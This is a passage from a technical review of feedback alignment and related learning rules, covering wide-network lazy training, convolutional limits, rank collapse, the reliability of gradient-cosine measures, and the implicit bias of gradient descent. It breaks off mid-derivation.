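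One could further test the claim that DFA finds the best-aligned solution by taking a network trained by backpropagation, reordering its units to agree as well as possible with a given set of feedback matrices, and computing the gradient alignment. If it were higher than in the DFA network at the same loss, DFA would not have found the best-aligned solution. The weight cosines do not test this, since runs can agree with one another at a solution that is not the best-aligned one.

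It would also help to know when the runs become similar. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that the permutation that matches two fully trained networks also matches their partly trained versions from any point in training. This suggests that under backpropagation the numbering of units is settled early and kept. If feedback mainly assigns labels, the numbering in the DFA runs should also settle early, during the first rise in alignment. According to the paper, existing evidence supports matching only between pairs of networks, although its experiments with three at a time suggest that matching more than two may work better in very wide networks. Shared feedback should align all the runs at once, since it gives them the same reference.

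No independent repeat of the weight-cosine experiment seems to have appeared since 2021. In the closest follow-up, Srinivasan and colleagues tracked the angle between a two-unit student's output weights and the nearest equivalent of the teacher's solution. For deeper networks, they measured how far the product of the forward weights agreed with the feedback over ten runs, under their own learning rule, not DFA. They did not compare weights between runs. Habit may partly explain the gap. According to *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026), research on feedback alignment has mostly reported task accuracy and the cosine with the backpropagation gradient since the first papers. Both measures describe a single network, so neither can be used to tell whether two runs ended at the same solution.

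## When alignment fails: wide networks, convolutions and depth

Feedback weights can steer training only if the forward weights move far enough to reflect them. Calculations that start from zero weights guarantee this, because the final weights then come entirely from training. Ordinary networks start with sizable random weights, which may hardly change if the network is very wide.

### Lazy and rich training

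Researchers call training lazy when the hidden features (the hidden units' responses to each input) barely change, and rich when they change substantially. Width encourages lazy training because many tiny changes can add up. Take a network with $p$ hidden units and the output

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} v_k\, g(w_k \cdot x).$$

The output rises by 1 if each output weight moves by about $1/\sqrt p$ in the right direction. The $p$ changes add up to about $\sqrt p$, and the $1/\sqrt p$ factor in front of the sum reduces that to 1. With $p = 10{,}000$ hidden units, each weight changes by about 0.01, compared with a typical starting size of 1.

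### Fitting the data without aligning

Song, Xu and Lafferty (2021), in *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights*, worked out what this means for FA. They drew the starting weights and the feedback weights $b_k$ from a standard normal distribution and trained on $n$ examples with squared error. Their theorem assumes a smooth, bounded activation function with bounded derivatives, bounded data, and random hidden features that can tell the examples apart. A positive number $\mu$ measures how well the features do this. If $p$ exceeds a constant times $n^4 \log p/\mu^4$, along with a milder condition of order $n^2$, then with high probability

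$$\lVert e(t+1)\rVert \le \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\mu}{4}\Big)\lVert e(t)\rVert, \qquad \lvert v_k(t) - v_k(0)\rvert \le \frac{c\,n}{\mu\sqrt p},$$

where $e(t)$ lists the errors on all the examples and $c$ is a constant. The error therefore shrinks to zero exponentially fast, while no output weight moves far from its starting value.

The second inequality limits the weight alignment. At the start, $v$ and $b$ are unrelated vectors of length about $\sqrt p$, and the component of $v$ along $b$ has size about 1. Each of the $p$ weights in $v$ moves by at most order $n/\sqrt p$, so $v$ moves by at most order $n$. The cosine between $v$ and $b$ is therefore at most of order $n/\sqrt p$, which vanishes as the network widens.

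The theorem requires very large widths, since $n^4$ is already more than six million for 50 examples. But the trend appears at much smaller widths. Song and colleagues trained linear, ReLU and tanh networks on 50 examples, with 200 to 12,800 hidden units and 50 runs per setting. In all three kinds of network, alignment faded as the width grew.

To see how such a network can learn at all, consider how an error on example $j$ changes the output on example $i$. The output weights and the hidden weights contribute, respectively,

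$$G_{ij} = \frac1p\sum_k g(w_k\cdot x_i)\,g(w_k\cdot x_j), \qquad H_{ij} = \frac1p\sum_k v_k b_k\, g'(w_k\cdot x_i)\,g'(w_k\cdot x_j)\;x_i\cdot x_j.$$

Under FA, the hidden layer's contribution depends on the average of the products $v_k b_k$, which have random signs, so it shrinks like $1/\sqrt p$ as the width $p$ grows. The hidden weights still move, but their effects on the output cancel, and the output layer alone fits the data using nearly random features. Backpropagation has $v_k^2$ in place of $v_k b_k$. Because these terms are never negative, they don't cancel, and the hidden layer's contribution does not vanish at any width.

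Degeneracy breaking disappears in this regime. The output weights end close to where they started, so about half of them differ in sign from their feedback weights. Two runs that share feedback weights but have separate starting weights also end with almost unrelated output weights, as they would under backpropagation.

### A temporary penalty on the output weights

Song and colleagues also found a way to restore alignment. They add $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$ to the loss, which multiplies the output weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, in addition to the usual update. In a linear network, writing out all the updates gives

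$$v(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\, v(0) + W(0)\,q(t) + c(t)\,b.$$

Here $W(0)$ contains the starting hidden weights, $q(t)$ is a list with one entry per input, and $c(t)$ is a single number. The vector $b$ enters through the hidden weights, as in the two-weight example. Like the alignment matrices of deep linear networks, $c(t)$ is a sum of products of errors from different steps.

Without the penalty, the starting weights $v(0)$ keep their full length of about $\sqrt p$ and are much larger than the other two terms. The penalty shrinks them exponentially. It also prevents the network from fitting the data, so the errors persist and $c(t)$ keeps growing.

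Song and colleagues prove that a strong penalty, held for a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt p$ and then removed, leaves the cosine between $v$ and $b$ above a positive constant that does not depend on the width, the number of examples or the learning rate. The error still goes to zero after the penalty ends. The proof assumes that the inputs are close to perpendicular and have similar lengths. In effect, the penalty delays the fit until the features have had time to change. Each step moves a hidden weight by an amount of order $1/\sqrt p$, so after about $\sqrt p$ steps the total change no longer shrinks with width.

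The penalty depends only on the length of $v$, not its direction, so the preference for $b$ still comes from the training rule. In simulations, a permanent penalty also increased alignment in ReLU and tanh networks, but the loss then levelled off above zero. On handwritten digits, a network with 1,000 hidden units had higher gradient alignment and slightly better test accuracy with a penalty than without one. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not prevent alignment from vanishing in wide networks.

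### Which layers learn

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, extend this analysis to any depth and to a continuous range between lazy and rich training. They divide the network's output by a number $\gamma_0$ and multiply the updates by it. As $\gamma_0$ approaches zero, the network still learns at a normal speed but its features stop changing. A large $\gamma_0$ gives rich training, much as small starting weights do.

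For infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, they write the change in the output on example $i$ as

$$\frac{d\hat y_i}{dt} = \sum_j K_{ij}\,(y_j - \hat y_j), \qquad K_{ij} = \sum_{l=0}^{L} \Phi^{l}_{ij}\,\tilde G^{\,l+1}_{ij}.$$

The matrix $K$ is the effective kernel. $L$ is the number of hidden layers, and layer 0 is the input. $\Phi^l_{ij}$ measures how similar the activities of layer $l$ are for examples $i$ and $j$. $\tilde G^{\,l+1}_{ij}$ is the average product of the true backward signal for example $i$ and the approximate one for example $j$ at layer $l+1$. A set of weights can therefore contribute to learning only to the extent that its approximate error signal overlaps with the true one. For the output weights, the signal is exact and $\tilde G$ is 1.

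In the lazy limit, these quantities keep their starting values. Random feedback initially has no overlap with the true signal, so every term except the last is zero, and DFA learns only through the output weights. The same holds for FA with independent feedback. The remaining kernel $\Phi^L$ does not depend on the feedback weights, so feedback selects neither the weights nor the function, and every random draw of the feedback weights leads to the same predictions.

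FA recovers some learning in the earlier layers if the feedback weights have a correlation $\rho$ with the initial forward weights. Each layer further from the output multiplies the contribution by another factor of $\rho$. With three hidden layers and $\rho = 0.5$, the four sets of weights contribute with factors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, starting at the output.

In rich training, the overlap can grow from zero. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained tanh networks with three hidden layers of 4,000 units using DFA. Larger values of $\gamma_0$ led to faster training and higher final gradient alignment.

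### More alignment, less feature learning

One case has an exact solution. Take an infinitely wide linear network with a single hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs. Only one direction of the hidden activity then matters, the one that carries the target. Let $h_k$ be unit $k$'s response along it. At the start, $h_k$, $v_k$ and $b_k$ all have mean 0 and variance 1, $h_k$ is independent of the other two, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $v_k$ and $b_k$. FA changes the responses and output weights to

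$$h_k = h_k(0) + a\,b_k, \qquad v_k = v_k(0) + a\,h_k(0) + \tfrac12 a^2\, b_k,$$

where the number $a$ starts at zero and grows while there is error left. The term $\tfrac12 a^2 b_k$ corresponds to the parabola in the two-weight example. The average of $v_k h_k$ over all units is $\gamma_0$ times the network's output. It works out as $\tfrac12 a^3 + (1+\rho)a$, so training ends when

$$\tfrac12 a^3 + (1+\rho)\,a = \gamma_0\, y.$$

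Suppose $\gamma_0 y = 2$, and compare independent feedback ($\rho = 0$) with feedback copied from the starting output weights ($\rho = 1$):

| Rule | $a$ | Feature strength, average $h_k^2$ | Overlap, average $v_k b_k$ | Weight alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 1 | $\rho$ | $\rho$ |
| FA, $\rho = 0$ | 1.18 | 2.39 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| FA, $\rho = 1$ | 0.85 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 0.85 |
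| Gradient flow | – | 2.24 | – | – |

Copied feedback ($\rho = 1$) ends with twice the alignment of feedback with $\rho = 0$ but changes the features much less. The output weights already agree with the copied feedback, so a change in the hidden layer immediately raises the output, and the error vanishes before the features have changed much. With $\rho = 0$, the hidden layer has to change further while the output weights align with the feedback, and the features end up even stronger than under gradient flow. The alignment of the copied feedback also falls from 1 to 0.85 during training, although the overlap grows.

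The same equations show how much selection to expect at different levels of richness. With independent feedback, the final weight alignment is $\tfrac12 a^2/(1+\tfrac12 a^2)$. Two runs with the same feedback but separate starting weights share only the $b_k$ term, so the cosine between their output weights is the square of that number:

| $\gamma_0 y$ | Weight alignment | Cosine between two runs with shared feedback |
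|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Even in this simple network, degeneracy breaking is a matter of degree. The feedback nearly determines the output weights in very rich training but has almost no influence on them in lazy training.

### Why convolutions cannot match random feedback

Convolutional networks restrict the weights in another way. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across an image and uses the same filter weights at every position. For a row of five pixels and a filter of width three, the layer's full weight matrix is

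$$\begin{pmatrix} c_1 & c_2 & c_3 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & c_1 & c_2 & c_3 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & c_1 & c_2 & c_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter's matrix has 15 entries but only three adjustable numbers, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. Under DFA, strong alignment requires a middle layer to resemble a product of two random feedback matrices, and the entries of that product have no such constraint. The filter aligns best when $c_1$ equals the average of the random numbers in the three positions it occupies, and likewise for $c_2$ and $c_3$. The cosine is then typically about $\sqrt{3/15} \approx 0.45$.

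The limit is much lower in larger layers. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, 3-by-3 filters and 16-by-16 images has 36,864 adjustable weights, but its full matrix has about 268 million entries, so the best cosine is about 0.01. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan, Refinetti and colleagues gave this kind of weight sharing as the reason random feedback works poorly in convolutional networks.

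Weight sharing cannot be the whole explanation. FA can send errors backward through a convolution using fixed random filters, which the forward filters could in principle match exactly, yet deep convolutional networks still learn poorly with FA. Chu and Bacho suggest that low-loss solutions may be too rare in such networks for FA to find one that is stable under FA's updates, but they do not test this.

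### Gradients that collapse into a few directions

*Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* points to a different obstacle in networks with one to four convolutional layers of 64 channels, trained on CIFAR10. The accuracy of FA fell as layers were added. With four layers, only the upper ones aligned with their feedback.

The gradients also had a low effective rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix really uses. To compute it, take the matrix's singular values (its strengths along separate directions), divide them by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and evaluate

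$$\operatorname{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while four with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 of the total give 1.18. Effective rank can also be computed for a sequence of gradients from a training run. In one comparison with a maximum possible value of 100, it was close to 100 under backpropagation but stayed below 20 under FA and ended at 12. Successive gradients pointed in similar directions under FA and in nearly unrelated directions under backpropagation.

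Fixed feedback helps explain this. With ten output classes, the error has only ten components, and FA always sends them backward through the same matrices. Backpropagation also starts from ten components, but the weights that carry them change during training, which brings in new directions. Alignment may add to the problem, because in linear networks that start from zero, the aligned weights of a middle layer cannot transmit more directions than there are outputs.

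If low-dimensional updates cause the failure, spreading them over more directions should help. The Muon optimiser does this by setting all the nonzero singular values of each update matrix to 1, so weak directions count as much as strong ones. In the four-layer networks, FA reached a test accuracy of 69.5% with Muon and 59.5% with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Muon also increased both weight alignment and gradient alignment. Conversely, keeping only the two or five strongest directions of each update barely affected backpropagation but severely impaired FA.

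These results are good evidence that FA needs high-dimensional updates. But the experiments used two random seeds per setting, and Muon also changes which solutions training reaches when the gradient is exact. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity over a batch of examples, gave similar gains, but it makes training easier in several other ways.

Neither batch normalisation nor Muon closes the gap with backpropagation on harder tasks. ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, reached 1.4% accuracy on CIFAR100 with ordinary feedback alignment, barely above the 1% expected by chance. Batch normalisation raised this to 37.1%, and adding Muon raised it to 46.1%. The best result with backpropagation was 76.8%.

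### Is alignment the right thing to measure?

Higher gradient alignment does not always mean better learning, though researchers often treat it as evidence that a rule is working. Nøkland cautioned that positive alignment gives a hidden layer a direction that lowers the loss but does not guarantee that training converges. Chu and Bacho, who derived positive alignment as a condition for a stable solution, later tested whether more alignment improves learning. They trained three networks on handwritten digits that differed only in their starting weights. The first started from random weights, the second from random weights with the same signs as the feedback, and the third from a scaled-down copy of the feedback. The first network had the lowest alignment and the best accuracy.

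This is a single example, but it fits the solvable case, where feedback that matched the starting weights produced more alignment and less feature learning. Chu and Bacho did not measure the features, so the explanation remains a guess.

They also tried to isolate the effect of the angle by training with backpropagation and rotating each hidden-layer gradient by a random perturbation of controlled size. After five updates, FA was more accurate than this perturbed backpropagation at the same average alignment. This may be because two updates at the same angle to the gradient can still differ in their components orthogonal to it. The random perturbation changes at every step, whereas FA's feedback weights stay fixed.

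In the same study, small starting weights led to higher alignment and better accuracy, but they also produced larger first updates. Some of the improvement in accuracy might therefore come from the faster start rather than from alignment.

*What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) describes cases where alignment looks acceptable but the hidden layers have learned nothing useful. Its test networks contain residual blocks, which add their output to their input. In the baseline, these blocks kept fixed random weights, and training changed only the input, normalisation and output layers. With two blocks on CIFAR10, the baseline reached 34.9% accuracy. FA trained the blocks too and reached 34.5%, with an average gradient alignment of 0.48. DFA reached 29.7% and backpropagation 60.7%.

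Average alignment can hide large differences between layers. In a network with four blocks, FA's alignment averaged 0.23, but it was 0.95 at the deepest block and 0.01 at the shallowest. DFA showed the opposite pattern, with 0.39 at the shallowest block and about zero at the deepest.

The cosine can also become numerically meaningless. Under DFA, activity in the four-block network grew to about $10^8$ times the unit scale. A final normalisation layer divides by the size of the activity, so the true gradient below it shrank to less than $10^{-8}$. At that size, the safeguard that software uses to avoid division by zero dominates the cosine calculation.

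Penalizing the size of each block's output fixed the numerical problem, but the cosine still did not predict accuracy. The comparison included two rules built for this purpose, State Bridge and Credit Bridge. State Bridge learns to predict the last hidden layer's activity and derives its error signal from that prediction. Credit Bridge learns to estimate a single value from each layer's activity and uses the gradient of that estimate.

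| Rule, with penalty | Gradient alignment in deep layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Bridge | 0.68 | 36.0% |
| FA | 0.42 | 36.9% |
| State Bridge | 0.32 | 45.3% |
| DFA | 0.15 | 36.0% |

The best-aligned rule did no better than DFA, while State Bridge performed far better despite having a lower cosine than FA. A cosine compares two directions at one point in training, so it doesn't measure whether many training steps add up to useful features.

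These failures limit where the claim about degeneracy breaking applies, but they don't refute it. The claim is about which low-loss solution training selects, and a network that cannot fit its training data has not reached any of them.

### Feedback that follows the forward weights

We can make the feedback follow the forward weights instead of keeping it fixed and waiting for them to align with it. The simplest version uses only the signs of the forward weights. For normally distributed weights, the cosine between the weights and their signs is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so this feedback is well aligned without any training.

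Robertson and Koyejo compared sign-based feedback with fixed random feedback and with a fixed copy of the starting weights, which corresponds to $\rho = 1$ above. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on subsets of CIFAR100, and ResNet-18 on subsets of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 classes. Test accuracies were:

| Feedback | CIFAR100, 10 classes | CIFAR100, 50 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 50 classes |
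|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, random (FA) | 55.2% | 32.6% | 49.6% | 30.9% |
| Fixed, copied from the start | 61.6% | 34.1% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| Current signs | 74.1% | 48.9% | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| Exact (gradient descent) | 75.8% | 50.6% | 67.5% | 53.4% |

Copying the starting weights gave a modest gain with 10 classes and almost none with 50. Keeping only the signs up to date closed most of the gap with gradient descent.

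Sign-based feedback does not favor one mirror solution over another, because reversing or swapping units also reverses or swaps their feedback. The rule can still have other biases, but the starting weights alone determine which mirror solution it reaches, as they do under gradient descent.

Learned feedback is less clear-cut because it may begin as a random matrix and change only gradually. Direct Kolen–Pollack, one such method, updates the feedback weights with the product of the hidden activity and the output error, so in the two-weight network $b$ changes at the same rate as $w_2$. From the earlier starting point $(0.05, -0.10)$ with $b = 1$, the weights end near $(1.47, 0.68)$, with $b$ near 1.78. Gradient flow from the same point ended on the negative branch. The initial feedback still determines the branch because $w_1$ responds to it before $b$ has changed much. With learned feedback,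 a selection made early can therefore persist even when later updates follow the gradient closely.

Other methods forget their initial feedback. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, add small random disturbances to the hidden activity and record how the output changes. A running average of the products of disturbance and response gradually replaces the old feedback weights. Once it settles, the approximate error signal is

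$$\tilde g = \Sigma\, g,$$

where $g$ is the true signal and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the disturbances, which describes their strength in each direction. If they are equally strong in all directions, $\tilde g$ is simply proportional to the true gradient. The random numbers in the initial feedback then have no lasting role, though they could still influence a choice made before they fade.

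Estimating the feedback this way takes many disturbances. Kang and colleagues therefore restrict them to the few directions in which the hidden activity actually varies. For a layer with $N$ units whose activity varies in $d$ directions, they estimate the average squared cosine after $k$ disturbances as

$$\frac{k}{k+N+1}\;\;\text{(all directions)}, \qquad \frac{\alpha\,k}{k+d+1}\;\;\text{(activity directions only)},$$

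where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in those $d$ directions. With $N = 1000$, $d = 50$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and 100 disturbances, the typical cosines are 0.30 and 0.73. After 10,000 disturbances they are 0.95 and 0.89, so the restricted version falls behind.

On CIFAR10 the restricted version still trained better overall, even where the unrestricted one had the higher cosine late in training. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the restricted version's early advantage in alignment and its larger steps along the true gradient. The restriction also biases changes towards directions that the activity already uses, but this bias comes from the data and the current network, and it does not favour one mirror copy over another.

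The feedback should therefore have less influence on which solution training selects as it comes to follow the forward weights, but how much less depends on when this happens. A direct test would be to train several networks from different starting weights with the same initial feedback, let the feedback learn, and compare the final weights.

### How far the methods scale

Fixed random feedback still struggles with deep networks and large datasets. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* cites earlier reports that DFA trains transformers almost as well as backpropagation. But in its own tests of a small vision transformer on CIFAR10, FA reached 16.3% accuracy and DFA 25.6%, both below the 57.0% that the same network reached with frozen random blocks.

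Kang and colleagues got further with learned feedback, training AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. They had to learn the feedback layer by layer because feedback sent directly from the output was unstable or much less accurate. Restricting the disturbances improved the result, but backpropagation still did better.

Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, argue that a single matrix is a poor substitute for the layers above, whose true feedback changes with the input. They attach a small two-layer network to each feedback point and train it to predict the correct label from the hidden activity. The slopes of this small network carry the output error back. They split ResNet-32 into four modules, using backpropagation within each module and direct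 feedback between modules. To separate the effects of learning and nonlinearity, they tested four kinds of feedback in this setup.

| Feedback between modules | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed matrix (DFA) | 72.7% | 27.2% |
| Learned matrix | 73.8% | 36.4% |
| Fixed nonlinear network | 76.0% | 40.1% |
| Learned nonlinear network | 85.4% | 55.4% |
| Backpropagation throughout | 92.2% | 68.0% |

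A fixed nonlinear network helped more than a learned matrix. This is relevant to degeneracy breaking because the network's random weights never change, so it could still give every run the same reference. Learning and nonlinearity together helped far more than either alone.

On ImageNet, Lin and colleagues' method reached 61.3% with ResNet-32, compared with 44.2% for DFA and 69.2% for backpropagation. With a small vision transformer, their method reached 66.3%, DFA 0.7% and backpropagation 73.6%. Both networks had only three modules, so exact gradients still trained most of the layers relative to one another. Dividing the network into more modules lowered accuracy. On CIFAR100, ResNet-32 fell from 55.4% with four modules to 50.5% with 16.

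## What ordinary gradient descent selects

When the feedback closely follows the forward weights, the update is nearly the true gradient, and the random numbers lose most of their influence. Training still ends at one of many solutions, though, and gradient descent is itself biased toward some of them.

### One equation in two unknowns

Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on a single example with input $(2, 1)$ and target 5. Every point on the line $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fits the example perfectly. The loss is $\tfrac12 r^2$, where $r = 5 - 2w_1 - w_2$, and its negative gradient is $r\,(2, 1)$, which shrinks during training but never changes direction. Gradient descent starting from zero weights therefore moves in the direction $(2, 1)$ and reaches the line of solutions at the point $(2, 1)$. This path is perpendicular to the line, so $(2, 1)$ is the solution with the smallest norm.

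Distorting the gradient changes where the weights end. Multiplying the gradient by $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ quadruples the second weight's learning rate, and the weights end at $(1.25, 2.5)$. Using only the signs of the gradient's entries leads to $(5/3, 5/3)$. Updating only the weight with the largest gradient entry leads to $(2.5, 0)$.

Each endpoint is the smallest solution under a different measure of size. On the line, $w_1^2 + \tfrac14 w_2^2$ is smallest where its gradient, $(2w_1, \tfrac12 w_2)$, is parallel to $(2, 1)$, which is at $(1.25, 2.5)$. For the sign rule, $2w_1 + w_2$ is at most three times the larger of $|w_1|$ and $|w_2|$, so the larger one must be at least 5/3. For the rule that changes one weight, $2w_1 + w_2$ is at most $2(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, so the sum of the absolute values must be at least 2.5.

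| Rule | Solution | Quantity minimised | Gradient alignment | Output for the new input $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $(2, 1)$ | $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ | $(1.25, 2.5)$ | $w_1^2 + \tfrac14 w_2^2$ | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| Signs only | $(1.67, 1.67)$ | $\max(\lvert w_1\rvert, \lvert w_2\rvert)$ | 0.95 | 1.67 |
| Largest entry only | $(2.5, 0)$ | $\lvert w_1\rvert + \lvert w_2\rvert$ | 0.89 | 0 |

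Distorting the gradient changes the solution and its output on a new input, even though there are no feedback weights here. A preference for high gradient alignment can't explain this, because each rule's alignment is constant wherever the error is nonzero.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) examines how far such results extend in linear models. With several training examples, the gradient is a weighted sum of their inputs, so gradient descent can only add such sums to the starting weights. It can reach only one solution this way, the one nearest to the starting weights. In the example above, a run from $(0, 3)$ ends at $(0.8, 3.4)$. The result also holds when each step uses only some of the examples, and it holds with momentum when the weights start at zero. Rescaling the gradient with a fixed matrix such as $\mathrm{diag}(1,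 4)$ changes only the measure of distance.

The sign rule doesn't generalise this way. One of Gunasekar and colleagues' data sets has the inputs $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 2, 0)$ with targets 1 and 10. Infinitely small sign steps from zero end at about $(0.33, 4.83, -4.17)$, which happens to be the solution of least length. But $(1, 4.5, -4.5)$ also fits, and its largest weight is smaller. Gunasekar and colleagues used these data to show a similar failure for another norm (a measure of a vector's size), and found no useful description of the endpoint for norms in general.

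### Classification and the largest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different kind of loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Let the labels be $y_n = \pm1$ and the loss $\sum_n e^{-y_n\, w\cdot x_n}$. If some $w$ classifies every example correctly, doubling $w$ lowers the loss, so no finite $w$ minimizes it. The weights grow without bound during training, and only their direction affects the classification.

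Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; y_n\, w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$. The vector $\hat w$ points in the direction with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. The theorem requires linearly separable data, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, and a small enough step size. It holds from any starting weights.

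Gradient descent approaches the largest-margin solution because the loss has an exponential tail. As the weights grow, an example with a slightly larger margin contributes exponentially less to the gradient. Eventually only the examples nearest the decision boundary matter, and the accumulated updates become a weighted sum of them, which is the form the largest-margin solution must have. Zhao compares this to selecting the shortest weight vector in regression, since both select one of infinitely many models with no training errors.

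Gradient descent converges to this direction extremely slowly. Suppose the only example is $(2, 1)$ with label $+1$, so the best direction is $(2, 1)$, and training starts at weights $(0, 3)$. After a million units of time, gradient flow has lowered the loss to about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, but the weights are near $(4.97, 5.49)$, still 21° away from the best direction. Soudry and colleagues show that this angle generally shrinks like $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Halving the angle therefore requires squaring the training time. The influence of the starting weights vanishes in the limit, but much of it may remain when training stops.

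The effects of other distortions of the gradient are also easier to describe in classification than in regression. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in any norm, with small enough steps, reaches the largest margin measured in that norm. This result covers the sign rule and the rule that changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry. According to *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023), gradient descent was the only first-order method known to have a bias independent of step size in both regression and classification.

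Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin result to networks where multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Let $\theta$ contain all the weights and $q_n$ be the output for example $n$ times its label. The normalised margin and a smoothed version of it are

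$$\bar\gamma = \frac{\min_n q_n}{\lVert\theta\rVert^L}, \qquad \tilde\gamma = \frac{\log(1/J)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^L}, \qquad J = \sum_n e^{-q_n}.$$

Once $J$ drops below 1, the network classifies every training example correctly, and from then on $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases under gradient flow. The two margins converge to the same value as the weights grow.

The limit need not have the largest possible margin. Lyu and Li prove only that every limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, known as the KKT conditions. A linear classifier that satisfies them must have the largest margin, but a network can satisfy them with a smaller one, and Lyu and Li note that such examples are easy to construct.

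The margin also can't decide between mirror solutions, since all the copies have the same outputs and the same $\lVert\theta\rVert$.

### Low rank and the limits of norms

Matrix completion is the task of filling in a matrix from a few visible entries. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) studied gradient descent on a deep linear network, which is a product of matrices $W = W_N \cdots W_1$, with a loss that counts only errors on the visible entries. With $N = 1$ and a start at zero, the missing entries never receive a gradient, so they stay at zero. With two or more factors and small starting weights, training tends to fill the gaps so that $W$ has low rank, meaning its rows are nearly combinations of a few patterns.

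According to Arora and colleagues, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that training a two-factor model from very small weights, with very small steps, minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. They proved this for a special case in which each observation measures $W$ through a known symmetric matrix and all these matrices commute. In that case, if training converges to a perfect fit as the starting weights shrink to zero, that fit has the smallest nuclear norm of all perfect fits.

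Arora and colleagues extended the proof to any number of factors, which would suggest that depth makes no difference, but in their experiments it did. They completed random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10, and when few entries were visible, three or four factors recovered the matrix much more accurately than two. In these cases, even two factors produced a solution with a lower effective rank than the one that minimises the nuclear norm, and adding factors lowered it further. When many entries are visible, the lowest-rank solution also has the lowest nuclear norm, so those cases can't distinguish the two explanations.

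The singular values show why depth matters. Suppose the layers are balanced, so a singular value $\sigma$ of the product comes from $N$ equal factors of size $\sigma^{1/N}$. If the data push $\sigma$ upward with strength $c$, each factor changes at rate $c\,\sigma^{(N-1)/N}$, and the product changes at rate

$$\dot\sigma = N c\,\sigma^{2 - 2/N}.$$

With $N = 1$, the growth rate doesn't depend on $\sigma$. With more layers, large singular values grow faster than small ones. Start two of them at 0.001, and let the data push the first with strength 2 and the second with strength 1. If these strengths stay constant, the second has grown to the following size by the time the first reaches 1:

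| Layers | Growth law | Second singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\dot\sigma = c$ | 0.50 |
| 2 | $\dot\sigma = 2c\,\sigma$ | 0.032 |
| 3 | $\dot\sigma = 3c\,\sigma^{4/3}$ | 0.006 |

If the first pattern already fits the visible entries, the error vanishes before the second pattern grows. The preference for low rank comes from these different growth rates, and it need not correspond to minimising any norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) makes the opposing conjecture that, for every norm, training fails to minimise it for some set of visible entries.

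A two-by-two matrix shows how far norm and rank can diverge. Let the visible entries be 1, 1 and 0, with $z$ missing:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} z & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is always −1, so the product of the singular values is 1. The nuclear norm is $\sqrt{z^2 + 4}$, which is smallest at $z = 0$, where both singular values are 1 and the effective rank is 2. At $z = 10$, the nuclear norm rises to 10.2, but the effective rank falls to 1.06. As $z$ increases further, the effective rank approaches 1 while every norm grows without limit.

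*Implicit Regularization in Deep Tensor Factorization* (2021) cites a class of completion problems in which gradient descent drives all norms to infinity while effective rank approaches its minimum. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) concludes that rank is probably a more useful description than norms. But the tendency towards low rank depends on small starting weights, and neither work offers a single quantity that gradient descent minimises in every factorised model.

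### The scale of the starting weights

Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that the scale of the initial parameters alone can change which solution training reaches. They used a diagonal linear network, which writes each weight of a linear model as $w_i = p_i^2 - q_i^2$ and trains $p_i$ and $q_i$. If both start at $\alpha$, the model's weights start at zero for any $\alpha$.

Apply this to the equation $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$, with inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. Gradient flow gives

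$$\dot p_i = 2r x_i\, p_i, \qquad \dot q_i = -2r x_i\, q_i.$$

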